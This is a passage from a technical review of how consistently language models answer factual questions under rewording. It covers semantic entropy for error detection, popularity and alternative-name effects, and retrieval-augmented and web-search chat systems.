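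The study measured agreement between answers to different wordings, and among ten answers sampled from the original wording at a temperature of 0.5. Asked five times for the occupation of Robby Krieger, a model answered "guitarist" each time. For Shozaburo Nakamura, a Japanese politician, the answers were "samurai" twice, "director", "film director" and "actor". A statistical model used the two agreement measures, the type of question and the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, as a measure of popularity, to predict whether Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, would answer correctly. The table shows how often these predictions were right.

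| Information used | All question types | Types with over 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "wrong") | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Agreement across wordings | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Agreement across samples of one wording | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of agreement | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Both, plus popularity and question type | 91.5% | 82.9% |

Agreement across wordings improved predictions of whether Flan-UL2's answers were correct by only 1.2 percentage points over all question types, because the model was wrong so often that "wrong" was already a good guess. On the easier types, the improvement was 5.7 points. Repeating the same question worked slightly better than rewording it, and combining the two worked better than either alone, so they provide partly different information. The paper reports its gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. For example, it reports the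 rise from 69.6% to 75.3% as "+8.18".

### Semantic entropy

Most later work on detecting errors from disagreement builds on semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how widely a model's probability is spread over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. If $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability of the exact text $s$ in reply to question $x$, a group $c$ has the total probability of its members, and the entropy is

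$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the exact texts is still 0.94. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, because most of the probability is now on one city.

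Many companies don't disclose their models' probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a discrete version of semantic entropy that only counts the sampled answers in each group, as Raj and colleagues' entropy measure does. The discrete version performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

Both studies measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Kuhn and colleagues reached 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022. Ten sampled answers to a question had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone scored 0.79, so most of the method's predictive power came from whether the answers differed at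 all.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact texts and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. In about a fifth of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one still had lower semantic entropy, meaning it was rated more certain.

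Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named KRAS G12D. The method measures this variation under a single wording, and they suggested extending it by rewording the question.

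### Varying the question as well as the sample

Resampling answers to a single wording can miss a dependence on wording. Suppose a model answers "London" 99% of the time under one wording of the Redpath question and "Edinburgh" 99% of the time under another. The semantic entropy is only 0.06 under either wording, so both answers look reliable. Pooling the samples from the two wordings gives an even split between the cities and an entropy of 0.69.

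*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of pooling. The method generates three paraphrases of each question, samples eight answers to each, and calculates the entropy of all 24. It also groups answers differently, using a combination of exact matches, embeddings and entailment. The researchers tested each change separately on 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the AUROC when the models answered without seeing any passage.

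| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Rewording only | New grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3 14B, SQuAD | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rewording alone helped slightly on TriviaQA and hurt on SQuAD. With better grouping, rewording added about 0.05 for Qwen3 but almost nothing for Llama 3. One possible reason is that reworded questions produce more varied phrasings of the same answer, which a weak grouping method wrongly counts as different meanings. Better grouping helped in every row. Abdaljalil and colleagues, who changed the grouping but not the questions, also reported gains, including a rise from 0.763 to 0.821 for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. However, they graded answers by embedding similarity, which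 may favour a method that groups answers the same way.

Other methods use rewording without pooling the samples. One of Kissling and colleagues' confidence scores is the share of five templates that produce the same answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes measuring how far the distribution of a model's answers shifts when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. A shift is direct evidence that wording affects the answers, but answers can be unreliable without one. If a model's answers split evenly between London and Edinburgh under every wording, the distribution doesn't shift even though half the answers are wrong.

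### Errors that never vary

None of these methods can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If a model always answers that Redpath died in London, its answers have zero entropy, just as they would if it always answered Edinburgh. Swapping the two city names throughout the data wouldn't change any agreement score. Adding samples or paraphrases helps only if one of them produces a different answer.

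Such errors put a ceiling on how well semantic entropy can perform. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers with zero entropy and $g$ the share of right answers with zero entropy. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half a success, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}fg.$$

If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones stay the same across all paraphrases, using consistency to separate right answers from wrong ones can achieve an AUROC of at most 0.82. If the share of wrong answers that never vary rises to 60%, the maximum falls to 0.64.

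As models improve, they may make fewer errors in total, but a consistency check may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while errors repeated across samples stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detection method in the study had serious difficulty with the repeated errors.

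Models can make confident errors even when they know the correct answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such errors with high probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of the errors on facts that a model knew came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Rewording the question might reveal some of these errors, because the model can produce the right answer in other circumstances, but it can't reveal a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

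*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found the same weakness when it compared several detection methods. Methods based on uncertainty worked best on responses labelled as unknown and less well on confidently wrong answers. Signals from inside the model were most promising for confident errors, although detecting an error often didn't lead to a correct answer.

A second model can also help detect errors that the first one repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that these errors often differ between models, and that adding information from another model's internal state improved detection in three model families. This would probably help less with common misconceptions, which both models may have learned from similar text.

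## Differences between relations, well-known and obscure entities, and alternative names

In examples from Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large named Cardiff as the capital of Wales under all three wordings, but it named three different companies, all wrong, as the developer of iCloud. Most of the evidence on why some facts get more consistent answers than others is correlational. Researchers can't change how famous a person is, so they compare different people, who differ in much more than fame. Comparisons between relations have the same weakness. Studies that swap one name for another name of the same entity come closer to an experiment, because the fact stays the same.

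### Relations

On ParaRel, BERT-large's pairwise consistency was 92% for the capital-of relation and 44% for owned-by. Its mean across relations was 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Models tended to be more consistent on relations where they were more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.82 for BERT-large and 0.67 for RoBERTa-base, the lowest of the models tested.

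That correlation arises partly because high accuracy leaves little room for answers to disagree. It is harder to explain why models are more accurate on some relations than on others, and there are several possible reasons.

A shorter list of candidate answers makes agreement by chance more likely, but list length explains less of the difference between relations than one might expect. BERT-large was most consistent on capitals, even though that list should be long, since few places share a capital.

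Names that contain the answer have a larger effect on consistency. Hagström and colleagues compared facts like "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia" with other facts from the same nine relations, and BERT-large's consistency was 0.26 higher when the subject resembled the answer. For LLaMA, the gap was 0.15 with 7 billion parameters and 0.10 with 65 billion. It shrank because consistency on the other facts rose from 0.72 to 0.76, while consistency on facts whose subject resembled the answer stayed about the same. Such a resemblance doesn't always make the answers consistent or correct. BERT-large gave Nissan as the producer of the Nissan Livina Geniss but Renault as its creator, and it attributed Yahoo! Messenger to Microsoft under all three wordings shown.

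BERT-large and LLaMA also scored lower on the 12 relations with overlapping answers, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland". But Atlas-large, which looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, scored 0.78 on those relations and 0.77 on the other 18. If overlap alone caused the disagreement, Atlas should also have scored lower on the 12 relations. BERT and LLaMA may instead have learned the facts in those relations less well.

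Another possibility is that writers state some relations more consistently than others. English has one usual word for a capital, but a writer can report ownership by saying that a company bought, controls or is the parent of another. Companies also change hands, so texts from different years name different owners. This explanation is plausible, but the ParaRel results can't separate it from the effect of how similar the test's paraphrases are. All three printed templates for capitals contain the word "capital", whereas those for birthplaces range from "was born in" to "is native to". A relation with one usual word will tend to have similar paraphrases, which tend to get matching answers.

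However, the test can't be the whole explanation. On the original-language relation, consistency ranged from 52% to 90% across models, even though they all had the same templates and list of answers. The models or their training must account for that difference.

### Measuring how well known an entity is

The usual measure of an entity's popularity is the number of views of its Wikipedia page, which PopQA records for both the subject and the answer of each question. Other measures are the number of links to the page and the number of Wikidata statements about the entity. The most direct measure is how often the entity appears in the model's training text, but few companies publish that text, and counting requires software that recognises the entity under different names.

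Page views are a reasonable substitute. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the average log probability a model gives the tokens of an entity's name without a surrounding question. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. A name's probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a person with a common first name and surname can score highly without being famous.

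The same study warns that ordinary tests confound popularity with how hard the question is and how plausible the answer looks. Well-known people are more likely to have well-known employers and birthplaces, which a model can guess.

Popularity affects accuracy differently across models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 entities in three popularity bands, measured by Wikidata statements. From the least to the most popular band, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of recorded facts it produced) rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Both rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09 in all three bands.

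### "Information anxiety"

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) concluded in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* that models are, surprisingly, more sensitive to wording when the subject is well known, a strain they called "information anxiety". They wrote ten wordings for each PopQA relation and gave them to five Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with 16 solved examples before each question. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one and took the standard deviation of the ten scores. This spread rose with the logarithm of the question's popularity. The published example is the screenwriter relation, for which four of the five models showed this trend.

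The spread of scores is a poor measure of whether answers agree. Suppose a model has never learned who wrote an obscure film and names ten different people under the ten wordings. Every answer scores 0, so the spread is 0 and the model looks perfectly stable, although its pairwise consistency is 0%. For a famous film, the same model names the right person eight times and two different wrong people once each. Pairwise consistency is now 62%, but the spread is 0.4. If each answer scores either 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of them are right, then

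$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which climbs from 0 to its maximum of 0.5 as accuracy goes from nothing to one half. A model that is nearly always wrong about obscure films and sometimes right about famous ones would produce the published trend without being any less consistent on the famous ones.

Some of the ten wordings also change the meaning of the question. For capitals, one wording begins "What is the primary city in", and another is about which urban centre "holds a central role" in the country. For Turkey, Istanbul is a fair answer to both, although the capital is Ankara. Such wordings could affect answers about famous countries more, because a model can name several cities there and may give the wrong one. For sport, one wording is about which recreational sport a player enjoys, which may not be the one they play professionally.

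Bajpai and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity, which avoids the problem of wrong answers scoring zero. They compared batches of 50 questions from the top and bottom of the popularity range. For popular questions, activity in the middle layers differed more between wordings, and the words naming the subject and the relation received less weight. But the models also reached the correct answer in earlier layers for popular questions and gave it a higher final probability. Those results fit poorly with the paper's summary, in which answers to popular questions become less accurate. Bajpai and colleagues also report that the 70-billion-parameter model keeps facts about different relations less separate when the subjects are popular, but this result is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold ($p = 0.097$).

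Newer studies offer only indirect evidence about the claim, and that evidence suggests the opposite. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) extracted facts from a model several times under various settings. Similarity between runs rose roughly linearly with popularity across five bands. The study isn't a replication because it varied the extraction process rather than the wording of one question.

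*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two results. The study used four wordings of a prompt to ask 36 models whether they recognised 136 entities. Any two wordings produced the same verdict in 90–91% of cases, and the disagreements were concentrated on entities that a model barely recognised or narrowly failed to recognise. Models reliably recognised the most famous entities and reliably failed to recognise the most obscure.

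If factual answers follow the same pattern, wording matters most for questions of intermediate difficulty, and whether consistency rises or falls with popularity depends on which part of the difficulty range a study covers. A "popular" screenwriter may well be a borderline case for a small Llama-2 model, while a stronger model would answer questions about the same person reliably. This pattern applies to changes between right and wrong answers, or between answering and abstaining. A model that always guesses can still give a different wrong answer to each paraphrase of a question about the most obscure entities.

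### One fact under two names

Changing the subject's name in a question is a harder test than rewording the question and keeping the name. A model that correctly answers where Pelé was born may fail when the question uses his full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento, because it must also have learned that both names refer to the same man and use that information to answer.

A made-up example shows how fame and naming interact. Suppose a model correctly answers a birthplace question that uses a footballer's rare name only if it would answer correctly with the common name and also connects the two names. Assume that these two conditions are independent and that the model never guesses correctly.

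| Footballers | Right under common name | Names connected | Right under rare name | Right under common name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Obscure | 30% | 20% | 6% | 24% |
| Very obscure | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

When the name is changed, the model loses 10% of its correct answers about famous players and 80% of those about the other two groups. Yet the share of questions whose grade changes is lowest for the very obscure players, because the model is nearly always wrong about them under either name. A study that reported only grade changes would therefore make the answers about those players look the most stable.

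Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their pilot on PopQA used 14,489 pairs of names, each made up of an article's title and an alternative name. For each pair, they asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, the same question with each name.

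| | Right under the title | Wrong under the title |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the other name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs, but it was wrong under both names in nearly half of all pairs. Of the pairs where it was right under at least one name, 44% were wrong under the other.

Accuracy fell from 49% to 34% when another name replaced an entity's Wikipedia title, with more than four correct answers lost for every one gained. But the alternative name sometimes helped. Pythia-12B gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro, but correctly answered soccer when the question used the name Pepillo II. Wikipedia's editors choose titles for human readers, and the title isn't necessarily the name under which a model has learned the most.

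For the main study, Nishida and colleagues built a dataset of 15,888 pairs from 14,672 facts and tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The type of name made a large difference:

- Spelling variants were the safest. Pythia-12B gave the same birthplace for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee".
- Misspellings and other common errors fell in between. Pythia-12B knew that Stan Coveleski was a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor.
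- Alternative names and abbreviations did worst. Asked about David Guetta, Pythia-12B answered "DJ", but it answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Initialisms were especially difficult, while long versions of a name did better, perhaps because they keep more of the familiar words.

Larger models in the same family tended to be more consistent, with exceptions. None of the 13 models was fully consistent. The pattern was much the same with a second wording of the questions.

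Some of these changes may be due to ambiguous names rather than the model. The alternative names include nearly 1,000 bare surnames and about 400 given names. Nishida and colleagues removed any alternative name that exactly matched another entity's main name in Wikidata, but a surname alone can still refer to the wrong person.

### Whether the rarer name does worse

Nishida and colleagues also tested whether a name's rarity matters separately from the entity's obscurity. For models whose training text is public, they counted how often the text mentions an entity under any name and how often it uses the name in the question. The two counts rise together, so they calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count correlates with accuracy after accounting for the other.

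| Model and type of name | All mentions of the entity | Mentions under this name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, article titles | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other names | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, article titles | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other names | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Models did somewhat worse with rarer alternative names, even when the training text mentioned the entities equally often. They did better when the entity had more total mentions, whichever name the question used. Some of what a model learns under one name therefore seems to carry over to others. If models stored facts separately for each name, mentions of "Pelé" would not help them answer questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento".

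These correlations are weak. Even without removing anything, the entity's frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in Pythia-12B's accuracy, partly because one or two right-or-wrong answers are a noisy measure of what a model knows. The analysis also had to exclude names that the counting software never found in the training text. Only 14% of the questions remained, and most of the rarest names were missing.

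The way training text refers to an entity may matter, as well as how often it does so. *LMEnt* (2025) found that whether a model learns a fact is related to the form of the mentions, for example "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president" or "he". The number of times a fact appeared did not fully explain what the model learned or forgot.

### Names that a model can match but doesn't use

A model may fail under an alias because it doesn't know that the names match. Nishida and colleagues tested this by asking Pythia-12B directly, with questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for *The New York Times*. It accepted 33% of the true matches and 29% of the false ones, so it could barely tell them apart. But it accepted true matches about as often for initialisms (50%) as for long names (46%), although initialisms changed its answers to factual questions much more often. Yes-or-no questions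 may also be a poor test of what this model knows, since it had a strong tendency to say no.

Drug names provide a clearer case, because a model can match a brand name to its generic name and still answer less accurately when one replaces the other. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names in multiple-choice medical exam questions, for example Advil for ibuprofen. Two physicians removed questions that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models picked the matching name more than 97% of the time when asked directly. *When helpfulness backfires* likewise reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 models matched drug names almost perfectly.

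Brand names were rarer than generic names in the public training corpora that Gallifant and colleagues searched, which fits the idea that models do worse with rarer names. They also suspect that models had memorised exam questions, which nearly always use the generic name. One large corpus contained parts of 99% of the test questions in one exam set, MedQA, but only 34% of those in the other, MedMCQA. If changing the name makes a memorised question harder to recognise, scores should have fallen further on MedQA, but they fell further on MedMCQA. Perhaps the models had memorised MedQA so thoroughly that changing one word made little difference. The evidence doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the rarer name and how much to the change in a memorised question.

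*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compared prompts in which Google Translate had sometimes chosen a different version of the subject's name. These differences had no significant effect, and the fluency of the whole sentence mattered more. Many of the variants were probably mild, such as a more neutral form of a Russian personal name, so the result is compatible with the small effect of spelling variants in the larger study. MyriadLAMA, the test by Zhao and colleagues, uses between two and three names per subject on average, but its overall consistency score doesn't separate the effect of the names from that of the templates.

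Translating a question changes its wording and often the name in it as well, so differences between languages combine the effects of both. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) compared how models ranked the same candidate answers in 17 languages. On a scale where 100% means identical rankings, BLOOM-3b averaged 25% between pairs of languages, and a fivefold increase in model size added only about 2 points. Agreement was higher between several languages that use the Latin alphabet, including Vietnamese and Turkish, which differ greatly from English in grammar and origin. One reason could be that people's names are often spelled the same in these languages.

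## Systems that look up documents before answering

Many chat products search for relevant documents and give them to the language model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In principle, this should make answers more consistent. If every wording of the Redpath question brought up the same biography, the model could copy "Edinburgh" from it each time. But the search results also depend on how the question is worded.

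### Where the wording enters

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits a collection such as Wikipedia into short passages. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the few with the highest scores. A sparse retriever, such as the widely used BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever compares the question's embedding with each passage's embedding. The system then puts these passages into a prompt with the question, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer.

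If $R(q)$ is the set of passages retrieved for question $q$, the answer is

$$y = \text{LLM}(q, R(q)).$$

The question appears twice in this formula, so rewording it can change the answer in two ways. "Passed away" and "died" may retrieve different passages, and even if they retrieve the same ones, the generator receives a different prompt. Different passages can still lead to the same answer, since two articles may both say that Redpath died in Edinburgh. But if one wording retrieves only a list of Scottish painters, the generator has to rely on what it learned in training.

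### The Atlas experiments

In 2023, Hagström and colleagues tested both effects with Atlas, which retrieved 20 passages for each fill-in-the-blank query in ParaRel\*. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

| System | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-base (330 million parameters) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-large (880 million) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
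| Atlas-base without passages | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Atlas-base was slightly more consistent than LLaMA 65B, which has about 200 times as many parameters, and the two had nearly the same all-correct rate. They were trained on different data, so retrieval may not account for the whole result. Comparing Atlas-base with and without its retrieved passages is a closer comparison, though Atlas had not been trained to work without them. T5-base, the model that Atlas-base's generator was developed from, did about as badly as Atlas-base without passages, with a consistency of 0.59 and an accuracy of 0.39.

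On average, two wordings of the same query had 51% of their retrieved passages in common, compared with about 1% for queries about different subjects in the same relation. The correlation between passage overlap and whether the answers agreed was only 0.16. Hagström and colleagues had expected some correlation but couldn't fully explain why it was so low.

They then gave the generator the same passages for every wording. When these came from a search for one of the wordings, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.79, while accuracy stayed at 0.80. When they came from a search about a different subject, consistency fell to 0.61, and with random passages it fell to 0.58. Accuracy was 0.42 in both cases, about what Atlas-base achieved with no passages. Identical passages therefore helped only when they were relevant. Even with relevant passages, 21% of answer pairs disagreed, and the retriever can't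 have caused this. Some of the disagreements may come from faults in ParaRel\*, such as its unidiomatic templates.

### Separating the retriever from the generator

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, applied a similar approach to questions with free-form answers. The paper is mainly about Con-RAG, a method for training the generator, but it first measures how consistent an ordinary system is. For $n$ paraphrases $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of an original question $q_0$, it defines document overlap as

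$$C_{\text{ret}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{|R_i \cap R_j|}{|R_i \cup R_j|},$$

where $R_i$ is the set of passages retrieved for $p_i$. $J_{ij}$, called a Jaccard similarity, is the number of passages two searches share divided by the number of different passages they return in total. End-to-end consistency is the average agreement over all pairs of answers, as in Raj and colleagues' formula, when each paraphrase retrieves its own passages:

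$$y_i = \text{LLM}(p_i, R(p_i)).$$

Generator consistency uses the same comparison but gives every paraphrase the passages retrieved for the original question:

$$y_i^{\text{fixed}} = \text{LLM}(p_i, R(q_0)).$$

The researchers used five paraphrases per question, a dense retriever that returned five Wikipedia passages, and deterministic decoding. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages, and its last column is the difference between the two consistency scores. A larger Llama model judged whether two answers agreed.

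| Question set | Document overlap | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 | 10.7 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 9.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 | 10.9 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 | 21.5 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 | 11.4 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 | 15.0 |

TriviaQA asks for single facts, and the next three datasets require combining several. The researchers had the model write longer answers for the last two. An overlap of 32.5% is less drastic than it looks, because Jaccard similarity is lower than the fraction of each set that the two have in common. Two sets of five passages have a Jaccard similarity of 25% (2/8) if they share two passages and 43% (3/7) if they share three.

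Consistency can be high even when overlap is low. TriviaQA had the second-lowest overlap but the highest end-to-end consistency, perhaps because many passages contain the same well-known fact. MuSiQue's questions depend on a chain of facts, so a single missing passage can matter more.

The difference in the last column estimates how much inconsistency comes from the retriever. On TriviaQA, 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed end to end, and holding the passages constant removed 10.7 points, or about 48% of the disagreement. The share was 42% on MuSiQue and 25% on HotpotQA. In all six sets, more than half of the disagreement remained when the generator received the same passages every time.

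These shares are only estimates, because they depend on which passages the researchers hold fixed. In the Atlas experiment, holding random passages fixed lowered consistency by 16 points, so the same subtraction would give the retriever a negative share.

The shares also depend on which part of the system is held constant. Suppose answers disagree on 25% of pairs when both the question and the passages vary, on 20% when only the question varies, and on 20% when only the passages vary. Holding the passages constant removes only 5 points of disagreement, but varying them alone produces 20, so the first comparison makes the retriever seem less important than the second does. The estimates differ because, on 15% of pairs, either change alone would alter the answer. The study held the passages constant but not the question, so its results can't be used to estimate the size of this overlap.

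The scoring of short answers is also uncertain, because the judge saw the two answers but not the question. It had to decide whether "Edinburgh" and "Scotland" were consistent without knowing what had been asked. The paper also gives no margins of error. Its exact-match accuracies for the untrained system on the original questions are all whole percentages, which would fit test sets of about 100 questions each. If the sets were that small, score differences of a point or two would mean little.

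### Evidence from individual questions

Grouping the Natural Questions results by how much the retrieved passages overlapped between paraphrases gives stronger evidence that retrieval affects consistency.

| Document overlap | Share of questions | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 31% | 41.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 45% | 54.0 | 68.4 | 14.4 |
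| 0.5–1.0 | 24% | 64.9 | 69.2 | 4.3 |

End-to-end consistency was 23.4 points lower for questions with low overlap than for those with high overlap, but generator consistency barely changed. If the questions with low overlap were simply harder to answer consistently, generator consistency should also have been much lower for them.

This result also helps explain the weak correlation for Atlas. A single pair of answers either agrees or doesn't, so even a large difference in average agreement produces only a modest correlation across pairs. The three groups in the table imply a correlation of about 0.17, close to the 0.16 that Hagström and colleagues measured.

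Much of the inconsistency again did not show up in average accuracy. On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy was 56.0% for the original questions, 55.0% for the paraphrases and 58.7% for the paraphrases with fixed passages. On MuSiQue, about 11% of answers to the paraphrases contained the reference answer, yet 48.2% of answer pairs agreed. Pairs of correct answers can account for at most about 11 points of that agreement, so most of it must have been between wrong answers, unless the string matching missed many correct ones.

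Paraphrasing can change a question's meaning. When the researchers paraphrased HotpotQA questions without showing the paraphrasing model the correct answers, a question about someone's nationality became one about their "ethnic background", and exact-match accuracy fell from 37.0% to 27.4%. When they showed it the answers, accuracy was 36.4%. Without this step, errors caused by changes in the question could be mistaken for failures of the retriever or the generator.

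### Which part is more sensitive

Whether the retriever or the generator matters more also depends on the subject and the kind of rewording. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested four retrievers with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made questions more formal, added redundant words, introduced ambiguity or inserted typos. They measured whether each answer contained the reference answer, not whether the answers agreed with each other.

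Of the changes to the wording, a more formal tone affected retrieval least. Redundant words hurt sparse retrievers more than dense ones. A sparse retriever can match irrelevant words in a long-winded question, such as one that describes the Cannes Film Festival at length before asking for its dates. Typing errors hurt dense retrievers more.

Perçin and colleagues correlated changes in each part's performance with changes in the whole system's, using one dense retriever paired with Llama-3.1-8B. On Natural Questions, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.40 for the retriever and at most 0.16 for the generator. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, adding redundant words reversed the pattern, with correlations of 0.05 for the retriever and 0.35 for the generator when it received the correct documents. A better retriever might therefore help with one set of questions and do little for another.

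Some of these changes are not strict paraphrases. "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" invites speculation, unlike the original question about when it takes place. The results for ambiguity therefore reflect both the new wording and a less definite question.

### Chat products that search the web

The web and the software behind commercial products keep changing, so a control that repeats the same wording is especially important here. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, provide one for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In July 2026, they sent each of 200 prompts to each product 50 times from each of two countries, collecting 60,000 responses. Two responses to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time.

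The researchers chose prompts that call for a list and rejected those with a single answer. Two different first items could therefore both be correct, so the figure isn't an error rate for factual answers. Prompts with objective answers also produced more stable lists than subjective prompts did.

Even when two ChatGPT responses used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average similarity of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical. The remaining difference could come from the generator, from different pages on those sites, or from parts of the system that outsiders can't observe.

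The websites that a product cites vary even more. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) compared citations for 30 queries and their paraphrases on nine OpenAI and Gemini models. For every Gemini model, the set of cited websites changed on all 30 pairs, although the paraphrases differed from the originals in only about 13% of their words. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of websites was 0.13.

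Much of this change might have happened without any rewording. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated identical queries and found an average similarity of about 0.30 between the websites that Gemini cited, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The two studies aren't matched, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.30 only roughly indicates how much rewording adds. Citations are also an imperfect guide to answers, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that responses that shared more cited websites had only slightly more similar lists.

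Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary search results, so researchers can compare the two. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the sources behind the Overviews varied more than ordinary results did, both when they repeated a query and when they made minor edits to it. Wording also affected whether an Overview appeared. Google produced one for 86.2% of questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made" but for 76.5% of keyword versions such as "first cell phone call".

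### Does rewriting the query help?

Many systems rewrite the user's question before searching. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes systems that restate the question, add terms to it, or split it into several searches. If a rewriter turned every paraphrase into the same query, a retriever that always returned the same results for a query would find the same documents each time, so retrieval would no longer contribute to inconsistency. The generator would still receive the user's original wording unless the system gave it the rewritten version instead.

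However, the rewriter is usually a language model as well, so its output can also depend on how the user phrased the question, and rewriting may only move the inconsistency to an earlier step. Rewriting can also change the question's meaning. In one example from *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a model expanded a personal-finance question about "taking over payments" into one about e-commerce platforms. If it did this for every paraphrase, the system would consistently search for the wrong thing.

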